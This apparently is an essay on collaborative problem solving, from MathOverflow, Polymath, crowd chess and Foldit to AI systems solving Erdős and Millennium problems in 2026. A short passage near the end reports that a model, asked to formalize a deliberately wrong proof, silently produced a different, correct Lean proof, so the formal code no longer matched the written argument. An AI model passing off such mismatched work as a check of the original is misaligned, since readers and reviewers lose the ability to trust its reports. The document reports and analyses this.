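In *Collaborative Problem Solving*, Tausczik, Kittur and Kraut studied how people on MathOverflow work together on what they call "micro-problems". Other websites broadcast a problem to many people who each try to solve it alone, like the group members in separate rooms in Lorge and Solomon's model. On MathOverflow, people can also respond to one another's attempts. The researchers went through these exchanges step by step, classified the ways people collaborated and tested how each was related to the quality of the solution. They found that mathematicians reached solutions in various ways, including by improving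 an existing answer in stages. Small problems can therefore benefit from people building on one another's work as well as from being seen by more people.

Many people are willing to take part in MathOverflow because they can pick a question they know how to answer and need to read only one page. They do not need an overview of the larger piece of research, since the person who asked already knows why the answer matters and where it fits. This works only because each asker has already isolated a small question. MathOverflow shows that thousands of people will contribute to mathematics in public if the questions are small enough, but not that a crowd of this size can combine the answers into a larger result.

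The site also rewards small contributions with reputation points. In *Participation in an Online Mathematics Community*, Tausczik and Pennebaker compared a survey with users' posting records and concluded from the users' behaviour that building a reputation was an important incentive. Credit outside the site is less reliable. In *Citation and Attribution in Open Science*, Tausczik found that some mathematics papers cited MathOverflow as a legitimate source, but others had problems with references and attribution.

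### Which limits eased?

No project deliberately varied the size of its crowd, so the best available evidence comes from comparing projects that differed in several ways at once.

| Project or site | What a newcomer had to follow | Form of credit | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymath1 | Much of the discussion | Group pseudonym | 23 with notable contributions |
| Polymath8 | One of five parts of the work | Group pseudonym | A dozen or two active |
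| PFR formalization | One statement and the results it uses | Names on task lists | At least 17 |
| Equational Theories Project | One or more open implications | Named authors | More than fifty |
| MathOverflow | One question | Reputation points | 16,000 users on separate questions |

The most informative comparison is between Polymath1 and Polymath8, because both used blogs and published under the same pseudonym. Polymath8 divided its work much better and had a famous problem with a large audience, but Tao's estimate of its active participants is no higher than Nielsen's count for Polymath1. Giving participants less to read and attracting more attention were therefore not enough to produce a much larger group. The need for specialist knowledge seems the most likely remaining obstacle, since most of Polymath8's five parts required advanced number theory.

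The Equational Theories Project reduced this obstacle by choosing more elementary questions. It also offered named authorship and used Lean to check contributions, which let people find many of their own mistakes before anyone else saw them. These changes may all have helped, but the project's records cannot show which mattered most. The project still attracted dozens of people rather than thousands, and it depended on too few organizers and on a small group for the hardest cases.

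On this evidence, worries about credit and embarrassment probably kept some people away, especially junior mathematicians, but the knowledge required and the work of combining contributions mattered more. The last two were easier to manage when organizers chose problems with many small, separate parts. Tao describes this choice in his blog post *Mathematics Distillation Challenge* (2026). He has long believed that broad communities can work on problems that "may not be as deep" as those mathematicians usually tackle, and he gives the Polymath projects as an example.

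### Why blog-based projects became rare

The last numbered project on the Polymath wiki began in April 2018. Organizers have said little since 2024 about why so few followed, and the most direct explanation concerns a single research group. In 2022 Gowers announced a project on automatic theorem proving and said that he would be open to remote collaboration. Three years later, he wrote in *Creating a database of motivated proofs* that much less remote collaboration had happened than he had suggested. Part of the reason was that it would have been difficult to manage a Polymath-style project while also making sure that his PhD students had work of their own for their theses. He did not see a satisfactory solution. Gowers did not need more credit himself, but his students' need for it limited how openly he could work.

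New plans suggest that organizers also see management as a bottleneck. Gowers hopes to collect about 1,000 separate proofs from the public for his database within two years, and he expects to pay moderators to check them. Renaissance Philanthropy's *Polymath Plus* proposes a platform where AI would manage discussions as well as contribute ideas. The team includes Gowers and Jason Dyer, the teacher who was among the first to comment on Polymath1. In *Polymath Plus AI* (2026), Kalai, Hajaj and Kaminer also propose using AI for administration, review and moderation.

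Tao moved on to organizing formalization projects and the Equational Theories Project, so some of the effort that might have gone into new blog projects went into other kinds of open collaboration.

In March 2026 Gowers proposed another Polymath project, in *Group and semigroup puzzles and a possible Polymath project*. It concerns strings made from the letters a, b, c and d and their inverses. One may swap c and d when they are adjacent, and replace xyx with yxy for any other pair of letters x and y. A letter and its inverse cancel when they are adjacent. The aim is to find out whether an algorithm can always determine if a string is equivalent to the empty string. Gowers believed, relying on ChatGPT, that this was an open question.

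He turned the problem into a browser game with a video tutorial of under ten minutes, and he wrote an algorithm that had solved every puzzle he tried. Participants would search for a solvable puzzle that the algorithm couldn't solve, then use it to devise a better algorithm. Someone who found such a puzzle would make a useful contribution without following a long discussion, and others could check the find by running the algorithm. If nobody could find one, the group would have to prove that the algorithm always works, which would again require people who understood the mathematics behind the game.

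## How have crowds compared with experts outside mathematics?

Nobody has given a crowd and a single leading mathematician the same research problem and compared the results. A chess game in 1999 came closer to such a contest. The world champion, Garry Kasparov, played White against a crowd that chose its moves by vote. Anyone on the internet could take part, and none of his opponents was as strong as he was.

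### Kasparov versus the World

Microsoft organized the game, which ran from 21 June to 22 October. Kasparov moved every other day, according to Krush and Regan's *The Greatest Game in the History of Chess* (1999). Each move appeared online with advice from four coaches, all strong players aged 14 to 19. People had 18 hours to vote for a reply, and the World played the move with the most votes.

About 5,000 people voted on a typical move in the Kasparov-World match, and some 50,000 voted at least once. Most of them did no analysis. Marko and Haworth estimate in *The Kasparov-World Match* (1999) that 90 to 95% of voters saw only the coaches' suggestions, which leaves 250 to 500 who also followed the official forum. The forum developed a core of 10 to 20 regular analysts, about the same number of people as did most of the work in a Polymath project.

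One of the coaches, the 15-year-old US women's champion Irina Krush, connected this core with the voters. She writes in the second part of her commentary, *Kasparov Versus the World*, that no other coach read the forum regularly, as far as she knew. She also exchanged emails with stronger players and published a tree of possible moves, with the best known replies to each. The tree saved people from repeating one another's work and gave voters a detailed argument for the move she recommended. The World played her recommendation on every move from the 10th to the 50th, although some of those moves were forced.

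The table shows five important decisions in that period.

| Move | Who suggested it | The other three coaches | Winning vote and runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Krush | One agreed to back it | 53% |
| 15 | Jonathan Speelman, an English grandmaster | Each preferred a different move | 48%, 15% |
| 18 | Alexander Khalifman, a Russian grandmaster | All preferred another move | 43%, 35% |
| 26 | "Yasha", a forum member | All preferred another move | 42.61%, 42.14% |
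| 36 | Krush and the forum | Two preferred one move, the third another | 37.69%, 37.11% |

Krush had found the surprising queen move played on move 10. Kasparov called it a great move, and it took the game into positions that nobody had studied. According to Krush's analysis, the move that came second in the vote on move 36 would have led to a forced loss. If 5,000 people voted, it fell about 30 votes short of being chosen.

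### Where the World lost

By move 50 each side had a king and a queen, White had one pawn, and Black had two. Complete computer tables of seven-piece endings, available since 2012, show that the World could still have drawn with best play. The World rejected Krush's advice on the next two moves. The tables show that the position was still a draw after both, although many people blamed those votes for the defeat.

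The World's losing move was the 54th, when it gave up a pawn so that its queen could check the white king. Krush and others on the forum had recommended this, partly based on tables for simpler endings with fewer pawns. But another coach, Étienne Bacrot, had recommended a queen move that would have held the draw. The World had also followed Krush against the other coaches on moves 18 and 26, when her advice had worked.

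The win was still extremely long. Marko and Haworth report that Kasparov could have forced checkmate in 83 more moves, and that he did not find this win in his own analysis just after the game. The World made it easier for him on move 58, when an email problem delayed Krush's recommendation and voters chose a move that forum members knew would lose quickly.

The voting system was not secure. Bean, who kept an archive of the game, wrote that voters eventually needed only a valid email address. Some people claimed to have rigged the vote on move 51, but Microsoft denied that it was rigged. One participant then showed that he could cast 5% of the votes in a round by himself.

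Chess also lacks the kind of verification that Lean provides for proofs. After the game, Ken Regan, an international master who had helped Krush, expected to verify Kasparov's claims about move 54 in a couple of weeks. On his *Kasparov Versus the World* page, he explains that the work was far harder, and that another participant had refuted part of his analysis with a single queen check he had overlooked. A group in Lorge and Solomon's model would have adopted Bacrot's correct suggestion on move 54, but the World did not recognize that it was correct.

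### Did the crowd play better than its best members?

Michael Nielsen, in an essay also called *Kasparov versus the World*, argues that the World Team played better than any of its members could have alone, and perhaps better than anyone in history except Kasparov at his peak. Four of the moves in the table each came from a different person, one of them an anonymous forum member, which supports his view. On move 19, the forum also found a flaw in a recommendation by Khalifman's group of Russian grandmasters, though Krush later thought the grandmasters' move might have been playable after all.

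Kasparov also had an advantage that opponents normally lack: he could read the World's forum, and he said afterwards that he had used it to follow their discussion. He couldn't see the private emails, but much of the analysis was public. He also had time to consult two advisers and a chess program, so he was not playing entirely alone.

A chess player commenting on Nielsen's essay objected that the real opponents were Krush and Khalifman, with thousands of people following their advice. Another commenter, who had voted in the game, said he rarely looked at the other coaches' suggestions after move 18.

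Chess ratings give a rough idea of how surprising the result was. A player rated d points below an opponent should score an average of

1/(1 + 10^(d/400))

points per game, where a win is worth one point and a draw half a point. The first commenter put Khalifman about 150 points below Kasparov and Krush 300 to 400 points below. By the formula, Khalifman would score about 30% against Kasparov, which could mean six draws and four losses in ten games. Krush would score 9 to 15%. A close loss was therefore a much better result than one would expect from Krush alone, but Khalifman might well have managed it without a crowd. He won the international chess federation's world championship, a title separate from Kasparov's, while the game was in progress.

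The slow pace probably narrowed the gap further, because players could look up openings and try out moves on a real board. The commenter thought that at this pace Kasparov would be the underdog against three ordinary grandmasters analysing together. Nobody tested that guess, but it suggests that Kasparov is better compared with a team of grandmasters than with the average voter.

The game is good evidence that ten or twenty strong players can pool their ideas through a capable coordinator, here Krush, and do much better than she would alone. It is weaker evidence of what thousands of people add. Most voters supplied no analysis, and they nearly chose a losing move at least once. Krush also had to limit whom she listened to. After personal insults led her to stop reading the forum for a few days, she cut her list to about 20 people, and by move 50 she was reading fewer than a dozen.

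The World team's organization seems to have mattered more than its size. In 1996 the former champion Anatoly Karpov easily beat an internet crowd that had no comparable system for coordinating its ideas. Larger crowds have since had mixed results. Paul reports in *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world's top chess player* that Viswanathan Anand beat about 70,000 people in 2024. The following year, more than 143,000 people drew with Magnus Carlsen, who told TarjeiJS in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players* that they had played "very, very sound chess".

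The draw with Carlsen is weaker evidence for crowds than it looks. That crowd also had expert advisers (The Week in Chess, *Magnus vs The World drawn in 33 moves*, 2025), and any voter could own a program that plays better than Carlsen. In *Before Vishy Vs. The World, There Was Kasparov Vs. The World*, NathanielGreen (2024) thought programs would mainly prevent simple blunders, because people still have to agree on one of several moves that a program rates about equally. But avoiding mistakes may be enough to draw.

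### Foldit

Foldit is an online game in which players fold proteins, which are long chains whose three-dimensional shape largely determines what they do. In the interview *Protein designer David Baker*, the biochemist recalls that his group first asked volunteers to lend it computing time. The volunteers' screens showed the program trying to fold a protein. Some wrote to say that they could do better, and Foldit let them try. Players pull and twist the chain, and the game immediately scores the result by how stable the shape should be, so someone with no training in biochemistry can tell whether a change has helped, at least by the game's estimate.

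The best-known result came in 2011. Crystallographers had failed to work out the structure of a protease, a protein-cutting enzyme, from a virus that causes an AIDS-like disease in monkeys. Their X-ray measurements recorded the strength of the scattered waves but not their timing, and reconstructing the structure requires both. One way to get the timing is to calculate it from an approximate model of the structure, but the model must already be fairly accurate, and none of the crystallographers' models was accurate enough.

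Foldit players produced a good enough model in about three weeks. It came from a single team, the Contenders, and three of its members made the main improvements one after another. The first corrected part of the overall shape, the second improved how the interior packed together, and the third fixed a loop. The crystallographers then used the model to solve the structure. *High-resolution structure of a retroviral protease folded as a monomer* (Gilski, Kazmierczyk and colleagues, 2011) describes that structure in detail.

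The three players solved a problem that specialists had failed to solve, each building on the previous one's work, as in Lorge and Solomon's model of sharing. However, the crowd's size may have mattered mainly because it raised the chance that a few people with an unusual talent for the game would try it. Conventional training would probably not have identified these people, so the game was partly a way to find them.

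A later competition compared players with experts more directly by giving the same X-ray data to trained crystallographers, undergraduates, Foldit players and automatic programs. *Determining crystal structures through crowdsourcing and coursework* reports that a team of Foldit players built the most accurate model, once the organizers had removed the parts of the protein that have no fixed shape. The contest involved only one protein, and the winner was again a single team.

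Players then moved from working out the shapes of natural proteins to designing new ones. Brian Koepnick and colleagues published the main test in *Nature* in 2019. They chose 146 of the players' designs, inserted genes for them into bacteria and checked the proteins that the bacteria made. Of these, 56 (38%) folded into stable structures, with 20 different overall shapes, including one unknown in nature. The researchers determined the detailed structures of four, and all four closely matched the players' designs.

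This result depended less on a single team and required inventing something rather than recovering an existing structure. But at most 56 players or teams can have led the successful designs, while Baker says several hundred people play at any one time. The researchers also chose which designs to test, so the 38% success rate reflects both the players' work and the experts' selection.

AI has since taken over the game's original task, so a biologist who needs an approximate model of a protein no longer has to recruit a crowd. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the structures of many proteins about as accurately as experiments could determine them, and crystallographers now routinely start from such predictions. Programs such as RFdiffusion, which Baker's laboratory released in 2023, also design new proteins. People still contribute through Foldit. *Reconstructing biological molecules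 with help from video gamers* reports that its players have improved models of structures that scientists had already determined by experiment.

### Do larger software teams produce more per person?

The chess game and the Foldit results are individual cases. Open-source software offers records of many teams of different sizes, but researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from these records.

Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi (2014), in *How Much is the Whole Really More than the Sum of its Parts?*, found that a project's output R typically grows with its number of active developers c as

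R ∼ c^(4/3).

Doubling the number of developers therefore multiplies output by 2^(4/3), or about 2.5, and raises output per person by about 26%. The pattern held for groups of five to a few hundred people, though projects varied widely. (The exponent for Polymath posts, 1.46, is slightly higher.)

In 2016, however, Ingo Scholtes and colleagues reported that output per person fell as teams grew in 58 software projects with more than 30,000 developers in total. They suggested that the cause was coordination, because developers in a larger team have to keep track of more people editing the same files. This is a version of Brooks' law and resembles the French engineer Max Ringelmann's finding that people pull less hard on a rope in a group than alone.

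Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of projects. Maillart and Sornette (2016), in *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, point out that Scholtes and colleagues started with the 100 most popular projects on the code-sharing site GitHub and included only those with at least 50 active developers and a year of activity. In the 2014 study, 134 of the 164 projects had fewer than 50 developers. They object that the later sample misses the period in which a project grows from a few people into a community. Maillart and Sornette are defending their own result, but the samples do differ, and both findings could be correct if extra people help a small team more than a large one. *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2024) describes another study with this pattern, in which the advantage of larger teams began to shrink above ten members.

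Averages can also mislead in either direction. Sornette and colleagues counted only active developers, which can exaggerate the benefit of numbers, as in the example of the hundred blog readers. Output per person can also fall when nobody has become less productive. Suppose a project has ten regular developers who make 100 changes each and 40 visitors who make one each, for an average of 20.8. If another 50 visitors make one change each, the average falls to 10.9, although the regulars are working as before and the project has gained 50 changes.

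Even if output per person really does rise with group size, cooperation need not be the cause. Suppose the share of developers who produce more than x is proportional to x^(−μ). In a group of c people, the most productive person will typically produce an amount proportional to c^(1/μ), because about one person in c exceeds that level. If μ is less than 1, the few most productive people account for so much of the total that total output also grows as c^(1/μ). With μ = 3/4, output grows as c^(4/3), the rate Sornette and colleagues found.

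In this example, nobody helps anybody else, but larger groups still produce more per person because they are more likely to include somebody extraordinarily productive. This is Gowers's argument from luck applied to productivity. Sornette and colleagues combine this explanation with one based on cooperation, in which one person's contribution prompts others. If cooperation causes the increase, output per person should still rise with team size when the most productive members are excluded, but if a few exceptional developers cause it, most of the increase should disappear.

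*Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* also examined how evenly developers shared the work. Teams were more productive when a few developers did most of it and incorporated occasional contributions from everyone else.

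## What happened when AI systems joined the crowd?

In the projects described so far, people supplied nearly all the new ideas, while computers searched for examples or checked results. In late 2025, AI systems also began to find new proofs. Many of the first proofs answered questions that Paul Erdős posed. An open community had already formed around these questions, so outsiders could follow much of what happened.

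### A catalogue of open problems

In 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom began to catalogue every problem Erdős had posed. By September 2026 his website listed 1,217 problems, 652 of them unsolved, according to *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a post by Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Each problem has a page with its history and a discussion thread, where volunteers point out old papers, clarify ambiguous wording and look for errors in new proofs.

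The site lists a problem as open if Bloom knows of no solution, even if one exists. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, said GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems (SiliconANGLE, 2026). In fact it had found published solutions Bloom hadn't known about. Michael Nielsen had hoped a public forum would turn up forgotten answers in much the same way, but finding them adds no new mathematics.

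In January 2026, AI systems solved problem 728 more or less autonomously, in Tao's judgement. The problem asks whether a!b! can divide n!(a + b − n)! infinitely often when a + b exceeds n by a given multiple of log n. (5! means 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1.) People on the site first had to reconstruct the question Erdős had intended. Kevin Barreto then used GPT-5.2 to find an argument and used Harmonic's system Aristotle to turn it into a Lean proof. Nat Sothanaphan translated the Lean proof back into ordinary mathematics. Others searched the literature and found similar results with similar proofs, but not this result.

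The solution takes n = 2m, a = m and b = m + k. The question is then whether C(m + k, k) divides C(2m, m), where C(r, s) is the number of ways to choose s things from r. This fails for m = 4 and k = 2, because 15 does not divide 70. Ernst Kummer proved that a prime p divides C(2m, m) once for every carry when one adds m to itself in base p. In base 3, 4 is written as 11, and 11 + 11 = 22 involves no carry, so 3 divides 15 but not 70. The proof shows by counting that some m in every long enough range produces enough carries for all the relevant primes at once. In this case the AI systems found and formalized the argument, and the people settled what the question was, checked whether the answer was new and explained it.

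### Easy problems and unreported failures

Problem 728 attracted attention because it was a first, but it was not famous. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom write that many of the Erdős problems AI solved were obscure, and that their solutions were straightforward variations on well-known techniques. They also describe a study in which Tsoukalas and colleagues ran a proof-searching agent on all 353 Erdős statements then available in one Lean collection. The agent settled nine statements (2.5%), which belonged to seven problems. Only four of the seven were clear-cut. The answer to another depended on which meaning of "density" Erdős intended.

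A few results have been much more important. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that the model used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. Mathematicians substantially improved the result within weeks. The sequence resembles Polymath8, where a crowd improved Zhang's bound, except that here the breakthrough came from an AI system.

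On 1 August OpenAI announced ten more results, with Lean proofs, from the model it later released as GPT-6 Astra. eWeek's *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* notes that the company also tried other major problems without success but did not disclose how many. Choosing the right problems may have been part of the achievement. A comment in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* points out that two older models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable, have since proved one of the ten results in ordinary chat sessions. By then people knew the problem was within reach, so they did not have to spend effort on dozens of others.

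Adamczewski and Bloom summarize a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians in which Tao argued more broadly that companies announce successes but not failures, so nobody can calculate a success rate. Companies often leave out the cost and the number of attempts. It is also hard to tell how much mathematicians helped and how much of a solution already existed in the literature.

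### Sixty-eight problems on a fixed budget

Epoch AI designed a test that avoids most of these difficulties. Bloom chose the Erdős problems still open in August 2026 that he considered most interesting and difficult, and he required that solving any one of them would merit a paper in a high-level journal. The chosen problems became 68 statements in Lean. They include the sunflower conjecture, which Polymath10 had tried, and the Polymath16 question of how many colours the plane needs.

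Lean made it practical to grade the answers. In the first round of another test, First Proof, AI systems together solved perhaps eight problems but also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage", the mathematician Daniel Litt said in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*. The organizers needed 30 expert referees to assess the 39 submissions in the second round.

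Epoch AI gave five models one attempt at each of its 68 statements, with limits of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Epoch AI then made more attempts with Astra, often with larger budgets, which brought Astra's total to five.

| Problem | What it asks | Astra's successes | Cost of each success |
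|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How small a set's largest number can be if no two subsets have the same sum | 2 of 4 attempts | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Whether certain networks that are nearly two-colourable can need infinitely many colours | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | How many primes must divide the sums of pairs from a set | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | How many connections force a network to contain every tree of a given size | 1 of 3 | $363 |
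| 571 | Which growth rates are possible for networks that avoid a smaller one | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | | 0 of 172 | – |

Problem 1, which Erdős posed in 1931 at the age of 18, concerns sets of positive whole numbers whose subsets all have different sums. The 16 subsets of {1, 2, 4, 8} (counting the empty one) have this property, and so do those of {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest number is only 7. Erdős believed that in any such set of n numbers, the largest must be at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. That fraction is 8/16 for the first set and 7/16 for the second, and mathematicians had found sets for which it is about 0.22. Astra disproved Erdős's conjecture by proving that the fraction can be as small as one likes.

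While trying to understand Astra's proof, Bloom rewrote it in terms of lattices (regular grids of points), which he found more natural. He and Adamczewski think mathematicians have not yet properly digested any of the five solutions.

### More attempts or a better model?

The benchmark scores alone are weak evidence that Astra is better than the other models. If each of the two solved problems had been equally likely to go to any of the five models, one model would have solved both 20% of the time. The repeated attempts are stronger evidence. Astra solved problems 74 and 126 in all ten of its attempts, never spending more than $300, while the other four models failed at both. If those four had each had a 50% chance on each problem, the chance of all eight failures would have been 0.4%. Astra's advantage on these two problems therefore came from being a better model.

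The three remaining solutions are harder to interpret. Each successful attempt cost more than $300, so the length of the attempts may have mattered more than their number. Astra also failed twice at each of problems 548 and 571, so repetition helped too. In total, the five solutions took over $220,000 of computing, about eleven times Epoch AI's figure for the cost of the benchmark run.

The 172 failures suggest that repetition has limits. If each attempt had had a 5% chance of success, at least one would almost certainly have succeeded (1 − 0.95^172, or more than 99.9%). If the chance was 1%, 172 failures in a row would be unsurprising, at about 18%, and 69 attempts at a single problem would give even odds of solving it. For some of these problems the chance may be zero, as in the last row of the table based on Lorge and Solomon's model, and no number of copies would solve them.

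Running the same model again produced some variety in its arguments, at least on problems it could already solve. On a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom found three distinct arguments among the six solutions to problem 74 and three among the four solutions to problem 126. The two solutions to problem 1 were essentially the same.

By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's results page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). OpenAI had solved many of them at once that month, when it released more than 700 proofs from a newer internal model. Repeated attempts with Astra had failed on most of the list, so OpenAI's success was probably due to the newer model. But OpenAI was not working within Epoch AI's budget, so it may also have used far more computing per problem.

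The test has other limits. Bloom's selection favours his own mathematical interests, and seven of the problems are about one type of number set. A model also gets no credit for a correct argument that it cannot formalize, which can be a severe disadvantage. The unit distance proof took 18 pages in ordinary language, but its Lean version was 1.2 million lines long because Lean's library lacked a deep theorem that the proof relied on.

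Epoch AI's agent could delegate work to subagents. On another benchmark, a set of 492 conjectures about sequences of whole numbers, an agent with this ability did no better than a basic one with few tools. This is some evidence against the idea that a team of agents beats a single one, although an agent that can delegate may not do so often or well.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

OpenAI used a far larger team for the Navier-Stokes problem. The Navier-Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for settling whether the motion of a three-dimensional fluid that starts out smooth always stays smooth. The alternative is a blow-up, in which the speed somewhere in the fluid grows without limit in a finite time. Charles Fefferman's official statement of the problem lists four results that would win the prize. Versions A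 and B are proofs that the motion stays smooth, while C and D are proofs that a blow-up can occur, and in these a smooth outside force may push the fluid.

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof of version C, which also settles version D. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company had been training a new internal model since 28 August. On 1 September its researchers heard rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium Prize problems, and they ran the model on all six that were still open. "We didn't expect it to solve any," the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026).

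The researchers divided the agents into groups, gave them different versions of each problem and let them communicate within their group. They also set some easier problems, including the blow-up question for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents found a blow-up with no outside force after about 50 hours. The researchers then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier-Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them on. A group of about 10,000 agents that had received these insights found the proof 88 hours after the effort began. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalize it.

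The agents working on Navier-Stokes sent 2.7 million messages, or about 31,000 an hour. Polymath1 averaged about one comment an hour. But the agents produced around 130 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), or about 48,000 per message. Unless the messages were very long, each agent must have done a great deal of work between messages. Gowers had asked Polymath1 participants to post half-formed ideas instead of working privately for long.

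### What made the difference?

Much of the strategy probably came from two mathematicians who did not use AI. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces it to Luis Martínez-Zoroa's 2021 doctoral dissertation and his later work with his adviser, Diego Córdoba. Their method combines an infinite sequence of layers, each a well-behaved solution of the equations, into a cascade that blows up. By 2023 they had done this for a version of the Euler equations. Each layer needed only a smooth outside force, but the combined force was too rough to meet the conditions of the Clay problem, so the remaining task was to make it smooth.

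Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI and a rival pair, New York University mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, both relied heavily on this work. Alpöge works at Anthropic but collaborated with Buckmaster privately. In August, the pair used several companies' models to find a blow-up for the Euler equations with a smooth force. They announced it about 12 hours before OpenAI's result. Fefferman called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

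The new model's contribution is harder to separate from that of the number of agents. OpenAI does not report giving 10,000 copies of Astra the same task, or letting a single agent run on the new model until it had produced 130 billion tokens. The researchers also switched to a further trained version of the model while the number of agents was growing. The Euler result is the best hint that ability mattered more than numbers, because nearly 100 agents were enough to settle a question that experts had studied for years. The agents' failure to solve the other five Millennium problems means little, because OpenAI moved them to Navier-Stokes after a few days.

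People also made important choices. They saw that the Euler solution made Navier-Stokes the most promising target, moved the agents to it and arranged for the groups to share their insights. Gowers and Tao had done similar work as hosts of Polymath projects. The rumour also helped because it suggested that at least one of these famous problems was within reach.

### Who deserves the credit?

Buckmaster and Alpöge had kept drafts of their work in Codex. Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether its model had trained on these sessions and said he got no answer. In its announcement, OpenAI said that its researchers and agents had not seen any of the pair's work before its release, but that it could not rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. By November, the company said an internal investigation had ruled this out, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number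 puzzle & fluid equations*. Nobody outside OpenAI appears to have confirmed the finding.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the company had known about the pair's work. In a post quoted in Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career*, he wrote, "We were curious if ours could do it too." OpenAI recognized that the pair's result for the Euler equations with an outside force came first and said that its own proofs were significantly different.

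The two sides had discussed credit before the announcements. By Buckmaster's account in Engadget's *What's going on with OpenAI and the Navier-Stokes controversy?*, OpenAI offered to let the pair publish their result a day before OpenAI published its own, or to have Buckmaster write a paper about the Navier-Stokes solution without Alpöge as an author. He declined both offers. Altman and Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher who took part in the talks, have posted their own versions of events.

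Disputes like this could make mathematicians less willing to work in the open. In *Open problems, open mathematics*, a guest post on Tao's blog, Auffinger (2026) suggests that the effort needed to turn an outline into a proof used to protect people who shared their ideas. If AI can now do that work quickly, whoever publishes an outline may lose the credit for the theorem. Auffinger writes that some colleagues have told him they will stop posting preprints, and that he now advises his students to be careful about sharing unfinished work. This fear of sharing is the opposite of what Gowers had expected from a public blog, which he thought would make people afraid of not sharing an idea in time.

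### What Lean verified

OpenAI's Lean code shows that the equations can blow up in the sense of Fefferman's version C, as long as the formal statement matches his. On 11 September the Clay Institute said that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that its own review would be "deliberately unhurried". Some experts are less satisfied because, according to Scientific American, many of them imagined the problem without an outside force and may see the use of one here as a loophole. Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a 79-page paper on 20 November that claims a blow-up with no force, but they had not yet released a data file that others need to check it.

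The written version of OpenAI's proof, which runs to 166 pages, is a separate matter. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, found that it does not correspond to the Lean code. They explain the risk with a simple example, the claim that

x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1.

The claim is true, because the left side equals (x − 1)²(x + 1). Bastounis and colleagues gave Astra an incorrect proof that factored it as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 instead of 1 at x = 0. When they asked for a Lean version, Astra produced a proof with the correct factors. Lean accepted the new proof, but the original was still wrong.

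They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's work. One lemma in the paper bounds a function and its first m derivatives using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest result in the Lean code needs m + 5 because it sums a different series. Elsewhere, both the bound and the argument for it differ. Bastounis and colleagues say that the Lean code does not show that the written proof is right, though they do not say the proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the code itself does contain a solution, and OpenAI says that its models may have found two different proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*.

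In September the mathematical physicist Gregory Eyink told Science News that he didn't think anyone had completely verified the written proof (*AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy*). De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, argue that OpenAI has provided an answer but not yet a solution, because mathematicians want a proof they can understand and build on. An agent that only needs to know whether the theorem is true can use the Lean result immediately, but one that wants to adapt the method needs a proof it can understand.

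### Hundreds of manuscripts and two more prize problems

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from the model behind its Navier-Stokes result. Many came with Lean proofs, and the company warned that the others could contain errors. Checking so many results takes a lot of work even when Lean confirms the logic, because people still have to compare the formal statements with the problems and read the arguments if they want to learn from them. At a Royal Society meeting on 29 October, many mathematicians criticized AI companies for publishing papers that people can hardly follow and for withholding details of other results. Kevin Buzzard said the companies were doing only part of the job.

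In November one mathematician, Alpöge, working with Anthropic's AI model Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that Gowers had thought unsuitable for a crowd. On 20 November Alpöge posted a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean code. A day later, the organization that develops Lean and another that supports its mathematical library certified that both the statement and the proof were correct. An article published four days after the certification says no outsider had reported checking the statement, but it does not mention the certificate. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can* reports that Alpöge chose the approach and steered towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then "far outpaced me", he wrote, and supplied key steps that he did not yet fully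 understand.

OpenAI's work on another Millennium problem, which concerns Yang-Mills theory, again drew on an earlier mathematician's methods. Physicists use the theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces. The first part of the problem requires a proof that the theory is mathematically sound, and the second, the mass gap, requires a proof that it predicts no massless particles. On 26 October OpenAI said that a model had proved the first part. Five physicists checked whether the roughly one million lines of Lean code matched the problem, and said on 10 November that they were satisfied. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they did not claim to understand the written proof fully, and that OpenAI had not released its 1,147 pages.

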